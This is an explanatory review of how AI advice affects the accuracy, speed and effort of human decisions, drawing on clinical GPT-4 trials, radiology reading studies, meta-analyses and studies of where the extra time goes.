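# Accuracy and time when AI supports human decisions

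## Accuracy, time and effort: what is being traded

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system advises a person who makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist sees a program's reading next to the scan, or a doctor asks a chatbot about a difficult case before choosing a treatment. The advice can make decisions more accurate, but it can also make them slower, since the person has to read it, compare it with their own view, and accept or reject it. Most research on such advice has looked only at accuracy, as Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, although time also matters in places like emergency rooms.

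### One decision

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple aided decision task. Participants see an X-ray of a limb with a line above it, such as "AI: Fractured", and press one key to agree or another to disagree. Each bone is either fractured or not, so every answer is right or wrong.

Accuracy is the share of these answers that are right. For tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a patient's treatment, accuracy is the score that experts give using an agreed marking scheme. One limitation of a percentage is that it counts all mistakes equally, so missing a fracture and putting a cast on a healthy arm are each one error. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) urge researchers to report completion time and the practical consequences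 of different errors.

Completion time runs from when a person sees the case to when they submit a final decision, including the time spent reading and checking the advice. A one-word label adds very little time, but a chatbot adds several steps. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, split the time for an AI-assisted task into writing the prompt, waiting for the reply, and reading and using the reply. Timing only the last part would make the tool look faster than it is.

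Effort is the mental work that a decision takes. Researchers infer it from behaviour or ask people about it. Yu and colleagues asked, using a short version of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that includes questions about how demanding a task was, how rushed the person felt and how hard they had to work. Effort needs its own measure because it doesn't always rise and fall with time. Someone waiting for a chatbot to finish typing spends time but almost no effort, while someone checking a doubtful claim under time pressure spends a lot of effort in a few seconds. A tool can therefore make work feel easier without making it shorter.

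To show that AI has changed accuracy, time or effort, a study needs an unaided baseline, in which the same or comparable people do the same task without AI.

### The speed–accuracy curve

Someone who glances at an X-ray will do little better than guess. With ten seconds they'll do better, with a minute better still, and at some point more time stops helping. The speed–accuracy curve shows how accurate a person is at a given task for each amount of time they spend on it. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014), a review of more than a century of work on the subject, describes the curve with three quantities: how long a person needs before they can beat guessing, how fast accuracy climbs after that, and the ceiling where it levels off.

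The usual explanation for the shape is that people collect evidence in small, noisy pieces until they reach their evidence threshold, the amount they require before answering. A person with a low threshold answers sooner, but a few misleading pieces can tip them into the wrong answer, whereas these tend to average out when more evidence is collected. People can therefore choose where they sit on the curve by setting their threshold. Heitz quotes the psychologist Edwards's complaint that the standard laboratory instruction, to be both fast and accurate, contradicts itself. Participants have to decide for themselves how to balance the two, and equally skilled people may decide differently. For this reason, Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, warn against using either speed or accuracy alone to measure ability.

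Researchers often describe the curve with an equation called an exponential approach to a limit. Written for accuracy, it is

A(t) = c + (L − c) × (1 − e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where c is the accuracy of pure guessing, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the time before an informed answer is possible, and r is the rate of climb.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person reading X-rays without AI scores 50% by guessing and 90% at best. The first 5 seconds don't improve accuracy, and every 20 seconds after that halve the remaining distance to 90%. Accuracy is then 70% at 25 seconds, 80% at 45, 85% at 65 and 87.5% at 85. Going from 25 to 45 seconds adds ten points, while going from 65 to 85 adds only two and a half.

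The evidence for this shape comes mostly from very quick decisions, many under a second. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018) argue in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* that something similar probably holds for most ability tests, where each question takes much longer, though they allow for exceptions. For a ten-minute diagnosis, I would not rely much on the exact equation, but it is reasonable to expect accuracy to rise with time and then level off.

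Tijmstra and Bolsinova also stress that each person has their own curve. Two people's curves can cross, so that one is more accurate when both have to hurry and the other when both can take their time. Differences between people can also hide the trade-off. If the most skilled radiologists are also the quickest, faster readings will be more accurate on average across a department, even though each radiologist would make more mistakes if rushed. A plot of many people's average times against their average scores therefore does not show any individual's curve.

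### Moving along the curve or shifting it

An AI tool can improve a person's accuracy in two ways. It can move them along their existing speed-accuracy curve, making them slower and more accurate, just as extra time alone would have. Or it can shift the curve, making them more accurate at the same speed. Much of the argument over whether AI advice is worth the time it takes is about which of these has happened.

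The invented X-ray reader from earlier normally spends 45 seconds and gets 80% right. Here are four invented results after the hospital adds an AI tool.

| With the tool | Without it, given the same time | What the tool did |
|---|---|---|
| 85% in 65 seconds | 85% | Moved the reader along the curve |
| 85% in 45 seconds | 80% | Shifted the curve up |
| 90% in 65 seconds | 85% | Some of each |
| 85% in 85 seconds | 87.5% | Shifted the curve down |

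In the third row, 20 more seconds without the tool would have given five of the ten points gained, and the other five come from the tool. In the fourth row, the reader would have done better to ignore the tool and look at the X-ray for the same 85 seconds. A study that compared this result only with the ordinary 45-second reading would report the five-point gain as a success.

The theory of evidence gathering suggests a possible cause for each effect. Advice that contradicts a person's first impression may prompt a second look, which amounts to a higher evidence threshold and moves them along the curve. Advice that points out something they would have missed gives them better evidence. Heitz notes that people commonly become both faster and more accurate when the signal improves, which no change of threshold can produce.

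Moving along the curve is still useful if people would otherwise stop too early, but it doesn't necessarily require AI. A hospital could get the same five points by telling its readers to take another 20 seconds.

Average accuracy and average time, with and without AI, can't show which effect is at work because they give only one point for each condition, which Heitz calls a snapshot. Researchers can trace the unaided curve by having people do the task without AI under several deadlines, or they can add a control group that slows down without AI. In the randomized trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, doctors who used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored higher and took longer. The researchers proposed adding a group told to pause and consider alternatives without the model.

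A tool can also change the curve's shape. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a tool lists features of the X-ray, that the list takes 20 seconds to read, and that it raises the reader's maximum accuracy from 90% to 98%. Accuracy now starts to rise at 25 seconds instead of 5. At 45 seconds the reader scores 74% with the tool and 80% without it, but at 85 seconds the reader scores 92% with it and 87.5% without it. Whether this tool helps depends on how long people have, so a study run at a single pace could show the benefit or the harm, but not both.

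### The four possible results

Measured against the unaided baseline, accuracy can go up or down and so can time, which gives four combinations.

| | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| **More accurate** | Clear win | Needs weighing |
| **Less accurate** | Needs weighing | Clear loss |

Health economists compare treatments on the same grid, with cost in place of time. Savitz and Savitz (2016), in *Can delivery systems use cost-effectiveness analysis to reduce healthcare costs*, explain that a treatment needs no further analysis if it costs less and works better, or if it costs more and works worse. Economists call this dominance. In decision-making, an option is dominated if another option beats or equals it on both accuracy and time.

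In the other two corners, which option is better depends on how much accuracy is worth. In the invented example, going from 80% in 45 seconds to 85% in 65 takes 2,000 more seconds per hundred X-rays and yields five more correct readings, or 400 seconds for each. This is the break-even value, the amount of decision time that one extra correct decision must be worth to justify the slower, more accurate option. Four hundred seconds seems short if the alternative is sending someone home with a broken arm, but long if a second reader will catch the mistake an hour later. For a faster tool that makes people less accurate, the question is how much time it must save to make up for each additional error. Researchers sometimes combine speed and accuracy into a single score, but the formula then fixes an exchange rate between them, whether or not anyone chose it.

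As long as the unaided curve rises with time, a result that is faster and more accurate must lie above it, and one that is slower and less accurate must lie below it. A person can have moved along the curve only in the grid's other two corners, where people are faster but less accurate, or slower but more accurate. For those results, it is worth asking how the same change in time would have affected accuracy without AI.

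### People alone, AI alone, and both together

A study can measure people working alone, people working with AI, and the AI working alone. Many studies don't measure the AI alone, which limits what they can conclude. Vaccaro and colleagues define human augmentation as people with AI doing better than people alone. Human–AI synergy also requires people with AI to do better than the AI alone.

Suppose a reader alone gets 80 of 100 X-rays right, the AI alone gets 88, and the reader with the AI's advice gets 85. This is augmentation without synergy. It could happen if the reader rejects 7 of the AI's 88 correct answers and corrects 4 of its 12 wrong ones, giving 88 − 7 + 4 = 85. To beat the AI, the reader would have to correct more of the AI's mistakes than they add by overruling it when it is right.

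Accepting the other 8 pieces of wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting the 7 good ones is underreliance. Overreliance affects time as well as accuracy, because agreeing without checking is the quickest way to respond. High overreliance can also occur alongside high accuracy. A reader who accepted every piece of advice in this example would be overrelying as much as possible and would still get 88 right, in a few seconds each. Reducing overreliance improves accuracy only if the person doesn't also start rejecting good advice.

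If the AI alone needs a second per image, it is both faster and more accurate than the reader and the AI together. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may stay in the process anyway, because law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation and because people may catch rare but very serious errors. Where those reasons hold, the relevant comparison is augmentation, which is how much better the person does with the AI than alone.

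Both terms apply to whatever a study measured, which may be speed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pool experiments that used different measures, including completion time, by converting every result to a common scale on which a higher number means better performance. They caution that this does not make a gain in speed equivalent to a gain in accuracy for practical purposes. "AI improved performance" may mean that people finished sooner but were not right more often.

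The timing of the advice affects all of these comparisons. In the X-ray task, the advice appears with the image, which Swaroop and colleagues call AI-before and radiologists call concurrent reading. In AI-after, which radiologists call second reading, the person decides alone, then sees the advice and may revise. Completion time includes both the first decision and the review of the advice. But researchers also have a record of the first answer, so they can count how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one.

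## What trials have found about accuracy and time together

In some of the studies that both timed and scored doctors, AI advice added time to each case, and in others it cut the time by a quarter to a third. Accuracy also varied, and gains in accuracy didn't reliably go with extra time.

### Two randomized trials of GPT-4

Largely the same team ran two trials in which doctors in general medicine used GPT-4 through the paid chatbot ChatGPT Plus. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) covers diagnosis, or working out what is wrong with a patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* covers management, or deciding what to do about it, such as which tests to order and whether to start a drug.

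Each doctor had an hour for written cases based on real patients, with instructions to put the quality of answers ahead of finishing every case. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other half to use only the usual resources. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 marked the answers against a scoring guide. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 on its own, and the graders marked its answers the same way.

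| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November–December 2023 | November 2023–April 2024 |
| Doctors | 50 | 92 |
| Cases per doctor | Up to 6 | Up to 5 |
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| Score of GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Adjusted difference in score | +2 points (−4 to 8) | +6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Time per case without GPT-4 | 565 seconds | 690 seconds |
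| Time per case with GPT-4 | 519 seconds | 802 seconds |
| Adjusted difference in time | −82 seconds (−195 to 31) | +119 seconds (17 to 221) |

The scores and times are medians for the diagnosis trial and averages for the management trial. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how large or small the true effect could plausibly be.

In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on accuracy than doctors without it. They took about 13.5 minutes per case, compared with 11.5.

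The GPT-4 group's average time per case was 111.3 seconds longer (801.5 − 690.2), but the researchers' adjusted estimate of the difference is 119.3 seconds. The raw averages give every completed case the same weight, so a doctor who finished all five cases counted for more than one who finished three, and quick doctors tend to finish more. The adjusted figure comes from a mixed-effects model, which allows for some doctors being generally slower and some cases generally taking longer. This gives slow doctors more weight and corrects for differences in which cases each group completed. The same adjustment lowers the gap in scores from 7.3 points to 6.5. Neither time figure includes cases that doctors were still working on when the hour ran out. The GPT-4 group completed 178 of a possible 230 cases and the other group completed 197 of 230, so the true difference in time may be somewhat larger.

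Part of the gain in score could have come from spending longer, which would mean that GPT-4 moved doctors along their speed–accuracy curve. But adjusting for time only reduced GPT-4's advantage from 6.5 points to 5.4. Each extra minute on a case went with about 0.6 more points, so two extra minutes would account for little more than one point. This suggests that GPT-4 mostly shifted the curve, so that doctors scored higher in the same amount of time. However, the researchers didn't assign doctors to spend more or less time. If doctors spent longer on the cases they found hard, then 0.6 points understates the effect of an extra minute, and GPT-4's own contribution was smaller than 5.4 points. The researchers have proposed adding a comparison group that pauses to think without GPT-4, which would better separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of extra time.

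The scoring method can also affect how much AI appears to help. The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* contains a sample case about a 72-year-old woman who develops short bursts of an irregular heartbeat after emergency gallbladder surgery. The scoring guide offers 23 points for steps such as testing her thyroid, considering her preferences about blood thinners and choosing a suitable heart monitor. One doctor's answers earned 21 points and another's earned 8. Graders gave credit for every answer that the experts had judged reasonable and took nothing off for wrong ones, so a chatbot that suggested extra reasonable items would raise a doctor's score even if the main decision stayed the same.

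Longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length and time, GPT-4's advantage fell to 3.3 points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.1. That adjustment may go too far, since a more thorough plan takes more words. It's reasonable to believe GPT-4 helped these doctors, but their actual decisions could have improved by about half the headline figure.

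In the diagnosis trial, neither accuracy nor time clearly changed. Doctors filled in a grid with their three most likely diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps, and graders scored the whole grid. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher and were 82 seconds faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. Doctors who already used the chatbot more than once a month gained 5 points and saved 140 seconds, but these differences could also be due to chance.

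GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it missed most of the improvement it could have offered. Goh and colleagues had carefully refined their own prompt, and they suggest that training doctors to write better prompts might close some of the gap. In the management trial, GPT-4 alone scored about the same as doctors using it, and neither trial showed synergy.

The scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 helps with management but not with diagnosis. The diagnosis trial had enough doctors to detect a difference of about 8 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one, such as the 6.5 points in the management trial. The evidence for a difference in time is stronger. The two estimates are about 200 seconds apart, and a rough calculation from the confidence intervals gives a margin of error of about 150 seconds either way, so GPT-4 probably did affect time differently in the two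 trials.

Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, suggest several reasons for the contrast, including the tasks, the scoring and the way doctors used the chatbot. They add that the extra time may have gone into useful thought or burdensome checking. One difference between the tasks that could matter a lot is that the management cases arrived in stages, and doctors couldn't go back to change earlier answers. Anyone who consulted GPT-4 at every stage had to prompt it, wait and read several times per case.

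### Faster and slower reading of medical images

Software for radiologists usually marks suspicious spots on a scan or gives a probability of disease, so they have nothing to type and little to read.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels that can burst. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans from 2021 to 2023, once alone and once with marks from version 4 of mdbrain, a commercial program, with at least four weeks between readings. The radiologists looked at the marks before the original images (an AI-before arrangement). In the table, sensitivity is the share of real aneurysms that the radiologists found, and specificity is the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared. Each cell gives the result alone and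 then with the program.

| Radiologists | Seconds per scan | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (3) | 228 → 164 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.66 |
| Moderately experienced (3) | 157 → 126 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Very experienced (3) | 154 → 118 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| All nine | 179 → 136 | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.79 |

Almost all of the gain in sensitivity came from the inexperienced radiologists, who had missed nearly a third of the aneurysms without the software. The other radiologists were already finding nearly all of the aneurysms, and the software saved them about half a minute per scan with no visible loss of accuracy.

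The inexperienced radiologists also raised more false alarms. There were only three of them, so the fall in specificity could be due to chance, but their other answers showed the same tendency. They rated 19 of 30 wrongly marked spots as certainly normal without the marks, but only 7 with them, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The most experienced radiologists rated 19 of the 30 as certainly normal both with and without the marks.

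The choice of scans limits how far these numbers apply elsewhere. Half the scans had a false mark, and the other half all contained a real aneurysm, so every patient without an aneurysm had a false mark. The specificity figures therefore reflect how radiologists handle false alarms. Specificity would probably fall less in an ordinary clinic, where many healthy patients' scans would have no mark. The researchers also chose scans by what the software had found, so the radiologists had little chance of seeing an aneurysm that it had missed. This makes sensitivity look better than it would be in practice. It may also exaggerate the time saved, because relying on the marks was a quick and, in these scans, safe way to find aneurysms.

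Radiologists also sped up with AI support in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), from 45.6 to 30.6 seconds per case, and their performance improved. The AI model alone took 4.1 seconds per case. The radiologists had to spot tumours that would light up after an injection of contrast dye, using only scans taken without the dye. The model probably gave them evidence they would have struggled to find by eye, which is the kind of help that lets people be faster and more accurate at once.

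AI can also make reading slightly slower without making it more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with disease probabilities from the 2019 AI model CheXpert, or with both the history and the probabilities. The researchers measured accuracy by how closely the radiologists agreed with a panel of five specialists.

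A reading took 167 seconds on average, and AI lengthened it by about 4%, or six or seven seconds. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that paid them by the case, and the researchers didn't explicitly tell them that the software was recording their time. They had an ordinary incentive to work quickly, which makes the small delay more believable. Seeing the clinical history also slowed them down, but it brought their estimates about 4% closer to the panel's verdict. The AI's probabilities took extra time without improving the estimates on average.

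This is surprising because the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they did move their estimates towards it. The average hides two opposite effects. The AI's advice helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and it did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form, it is

log odds after advice = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before advice)

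where the odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't. For someone who combined the evidence perfectly, b and d would both be 1, and the AI's evidence would count only for what it added to their own. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, so b was smaller than d. They also treated its estimate as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

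Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of disease, sees a faint shadow and raises the estimate to 60%. If the AI also gives 60% based on the same shadow, it has added no new evidence, and the radiologist should stay at 60%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as a separate clue and gives it full weight would go up to 69%. Giving the AI too little weight would only make good advice less useful, but counting the same evidence twice can leave people worse off than having no advice.

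The researchers consider the 4% delay negligible, and they assume that reading an X-ray takes the same time with and without AI when they work out who should read each one. The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, because the radiologists used the AI's advice so poorly.

Studies in working hospitals have larger samples, but their results are harder to convert into time per decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with no loss of specificity, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Workload here means the number of readings, which fell because the AI let many women's scans go to one radiologist instead of the standard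 two. The result doesn't show whether each reading became faster or slower.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, taken before and after the introduction of AI alerts. Diagnostic speed held steady while the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. The alerts may have helped radiologists keep up, but without random assignment, their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes over the same period.

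### The age of the systems

The two GPT-4 trials used a chatbot from late 2023 and early 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but recent reviews still rely on these trials. Sánchez, who last searched in August 2026, found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, by Goh and colleagues.

Barone and colleagues, who searched in September 2026, describe newer work on AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. In a 2026 study, AMIE managed 100 simulated patients at least as well as 21 primary care doctors did. The study didn't test how accurate or quick doctors would be with AMIE's help. In another experiment, 20 doctors used AMIE on 302 published cases. Their top ten diagnoses included the right one 51.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for doctors using ordinary search tools.

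Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did, so the scores from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to how much AI could help now. The time measurements may be less out of date, since doctors still have to type, read and check. But a better model could save time by giving doctors less to correct, or add time by giving them longer answers to read.

### Averages across hundreds of experiments

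In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A g of 0.5 means one group's average score was half a standard deviation better than the other's.

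People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which was stronger. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Many of the experiments used a single measure of accuracy, so these averages provide little information about time.

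Vaccaro and colleagues published the successor in October 2026. It covers only generative AI, and AI agents did most of the searching, selecting and data extraction. It contains 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The averages are similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second average comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, so the true gains may be lower.

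The researchers multiply each difference in completion time by −1 so they can pool it with accuracy. A tool that makes people half a standard deviation faster then counts as +0.5, the same as one that makes them half a standard deviation more accurate.

Combining accuracy and time into one effect hides trade-offs. In the management trial, the scores give a g of roughly +0.45 and the times roughly −0.28. Their simple average is about +0.08, which would suggest that GPT-4 made almost no difference, although it changed both. The real calculation gives results different weights but has the same problem, because the statistical model treats several results from one experiment as measurements of a shared effect, with some variation around it. A gain in accuracy and a loss of time therefore pull the shared effect in opposite directions, and the disagreement between them shows up only as variation.

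Including time could also affect the −0.35, because an AI working alone is usually much faster than a person using it. The brain scans, for example, took the model 4 seconds and the radiologists using it 31 seconds. In experiments that measure time, the AI alone will usually do much better on that measure, even if people with AI are the most accurate.

Separate averages for accuracy and time would be more informative, but they still wouldn't show whether people trade one for the other. Suppose AI improved accuracy without changing time in half of the experiments, and slowed people down without changing accuracy in the other half. The two averages would suggest that people gain accuracy by spending more time, although this didn't happen in any of the experiments. To find a trade-off, researchers would have to pair the change in accuracy with the change in time within each experiment before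 averaging.

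## Where the extra time goes

People using an AI tool spend time asking, waiting, reading and checking, and settling any disagreement between the advice and their own view. They also still do some thinking for themselves, though good advice may shorten it. With software that marks X-rays automatically, most of the added time goes into checking and settling disagreements. Writing a question for a chatbot can take longer than handling the answer.

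### Expected and actual savings

Yu and colleagues measured several of these parts in a preregistered study of 1,237 American adults. They wrote 24 short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist, finding a spelling mistake or summarising an article. They asked 401 people to predict how long the tasks would take them, alone and with help. They randomly assigned the other 836 to do the tasks either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a chat window on the same page. A hidden timer recorded how long this second group took.

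People expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task and a highly intelligent human helper to save them only 17. But people with AI took about as long as people without it. On average, people accurately predicted how long they would take alone, but they underestimated how long they would take with AI by nearly a minute.

AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder versions of the tasks but made no clear difference on the easy ones. Only three of the 24 tasks were clearly faster with AI: listing ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text. All three take a person a while to do but are quick to request.

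The worst result came from a logic problem that gave people a short argument about rain and rainbows and asked them to build a similar one about a pot of water on a stove. People expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took 111 seconds longer with it than working alone. GPT-4o tended to give long answers full of logical symbols, and one participant complained that it was "getting a bit abstruse". On this problem, people spent almost two minutes longer dealing with the reply than prompting.

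Reported effort still fell, by an average of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Effort and time were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.26). Yu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people may mistake an easier task for a quicker one, which would explain why they expected to save so much time.

The study can't show whether people using AI traded time for accuracy, because the researchers removed wrong and careless answers before comparing times. They removed 6.3% of answers from people working alone and 4.0% from people using AI, so the AI users were, if anything, slightly more accurate in the same time.

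*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version by the same team, with slightly different tasks. People expected to save 55.7 seconds with AI and actually saved 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. People with AI took 86.2 seconds per task on average, spending 48.7 on prompting and 37.6 on reading and using the reply.

AI saves time only if the task would take longer alone than asking, waiting and reading take together, which is why it can slow people down on easy tasks. The easy tasks took 60 seconds alone and 70 with AI, even though people pasted 41% of all prompts from the instructions. Naming the colour that white and black make took 35 seconds longer with the chatbot, while writing a five-sentence product review was 89 seconds quicker.

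When the researchers randomly assigned who would use AI, effort fell by about as much as in the smaller study. In two other experiments, people could choose whether to use the chatbot, and those who did reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. They may have turned to it when they found a task hard, so the randomized result is better evidence of how AI affects effort.

Experience didn't correct people's expectations. People who did their first two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who started by working alone. Those who started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

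### Waiting and checking

Waiting hardly mattered in the smaller study, because GPT-4o took only 2.89 seconds to reply. Models that reason at length before answering take much longer. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) timed four models on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering. The median time ranged from 32.0 seconds for xAI's Grok 4 to 57.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5, both released in 2025. These questions were far harder than Yu and colleagues' tasks, and the times include platform delays. Still, even the shortest median was longer than the 26 seconds that AI saved people on the harder tasks. People can do something else while they wait, but the decision is still delayed.

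Waiting takes up an even larger share of the time when an AI agent carries out a task in many steps. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people supervised agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as online shopping and image editing. Tasks took 247 seconds on average. The agent's own work took 78% of that time, confirming that the work was right took 13%, and finding out what had gone wrong took 9%.

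On these tasks, people who checked at points along the way finished 36 seconds (13.5%) sooner than people who checked only at the end. Early mistakes were less likely to affect later steps, and each check took 38% less time because there was less to review.

The time people spend reading depends on how much the tool shows. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people making estimates took 41.3 seconds without AI and 41.2 seconds when the AI gave only a recommendation. When it also gave evidence for the recommendation, they took 57.2 seconds, about 16 seconds longer.

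The format of an explanation also affects how long people take. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's prediction and then chose again. Compared with a prediction alone, highlighting the important data made the second choice take 1.9 times as long, a bar chart of the same information 3.2 times as long, and a written explanation 4 times as long.

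Many people didn't read the explanations closely. Researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown it missed the instruction. In all of these cases, the AI's prediction matched the participant's first choice, so they had little reason to read on.

### Agreement and disagreement

In the same study, people spent 54% as long on their second choice when the AI's prediction matched their first as when it didn't. Part of that gap could come from differences in difficulty, since people probably disagree with the AI more often on hard cases, which take longer anyway.

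Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, removed this problem by randomizing whether the advice agreed with the participant. Their 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard a recorded recommendation that confirmed or contradicted their choice. They took an estimated 4.7 seconds to make their final choice after contradicting advice and 2.6 seconds after confirming advice. They changed their diagnosis 46% of the time when the advice contradicted it and 1% of the time when the advice confirmed it. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't show whether the extra seconds led to better decisions.

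Conflicting advice can also slow people down. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people took slightly longer when they saw a second opinion from a peer who often disagreed with the AI.

With AI-after, even advice that agrees with a person's answer adds a little time, because it arrives too late to shorten their own work. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who already held an extreme view that the AI confirmed spent a median of 2 seconds on the advice before leaving their answer unchanged.

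For advice that appears with the case, the average time depends on how often the person and the AI agree:

expected time = P(agree) × time when agreeing + P(disagree) × time when disagreeing

where P is the probability of each outcome. The invented X-ray reader from earlier takes 45 seconds per image alone. Suppose that with AI, the reader takes 35 seconds when the advice matches their own impression and 75 seconds when it conflicts. If they agree on 80% of X-rays, the average is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 75 = 43 seconds, and the tool saves 2 seconds. If they agree on only 70%, the average is 47 seconds, and the tool costs 2 seconds. The tool breaks even when they disagree on a quarter of X-rays.

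Making the AI more accurate shortens the average reading time, but only up to a point. If, as before, the reader is right on 80% of X-rays and the AI on 88%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 27% of them (0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.88). The average is then about 46 seconds, slightly slower than working alone. A perfect AI would still disagree with the reader on the 20% that the reader gets wrong. The average would be 43 seconds, and every disagreement would be a chance to correct an error. Real mistakes tend to overlap because some images are hard for everyone, so disagreements are rarer than this calculation implies.

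Radiologists' reading times in a working hospital show a similar pattern. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists in South Korea as they read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months. The hospital's software marked possible abnormalities, but the researchers showed its results only in the second and fourth months.

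| Software's result | Seconds with result hidden | Seconds with result shown |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 13.1 | 10.8 |
| Possible abnormality | 18.4 | 18.6 |
| All X-rays | 14.8 | 13.3 |

The radiologists saved 2.3 seconds when the software found nothing and no time when it found something. The researchers didn't record whether the radiologists agreed with the software, so a result of nothing found is only a stand-in for agreement. They didn't measure the radiologists' accuracy either, so some of the faster readings could have been less careful.

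The overall saving of 1.5 seconds is probably a little too high, because the software flagged 37% of the X-rays in the months when radiologists could see its results and 45% in the other months. Shin and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have picked easy cases, since their worklist showed the software's scores. If 41% of X-rays had been flagged in both periods, the formula would give 14.0 seconds with the results shown and 15.3 with them hidden, a saving of about 1.3 seconds.

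The researchers also left out every reading longer than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total, to exclude interruptions. Some of those readings could have been long because the reader disagreed with the software. The pattern isn't universal. Shin and colleagues describe an earlier study of X-rays from health checks in which the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI, and normal images were the ones that took longer.

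*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports reading times from a much larger group, 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme. The radiologists could choose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram. The software tagged mammograms as normal if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for those with an alert.

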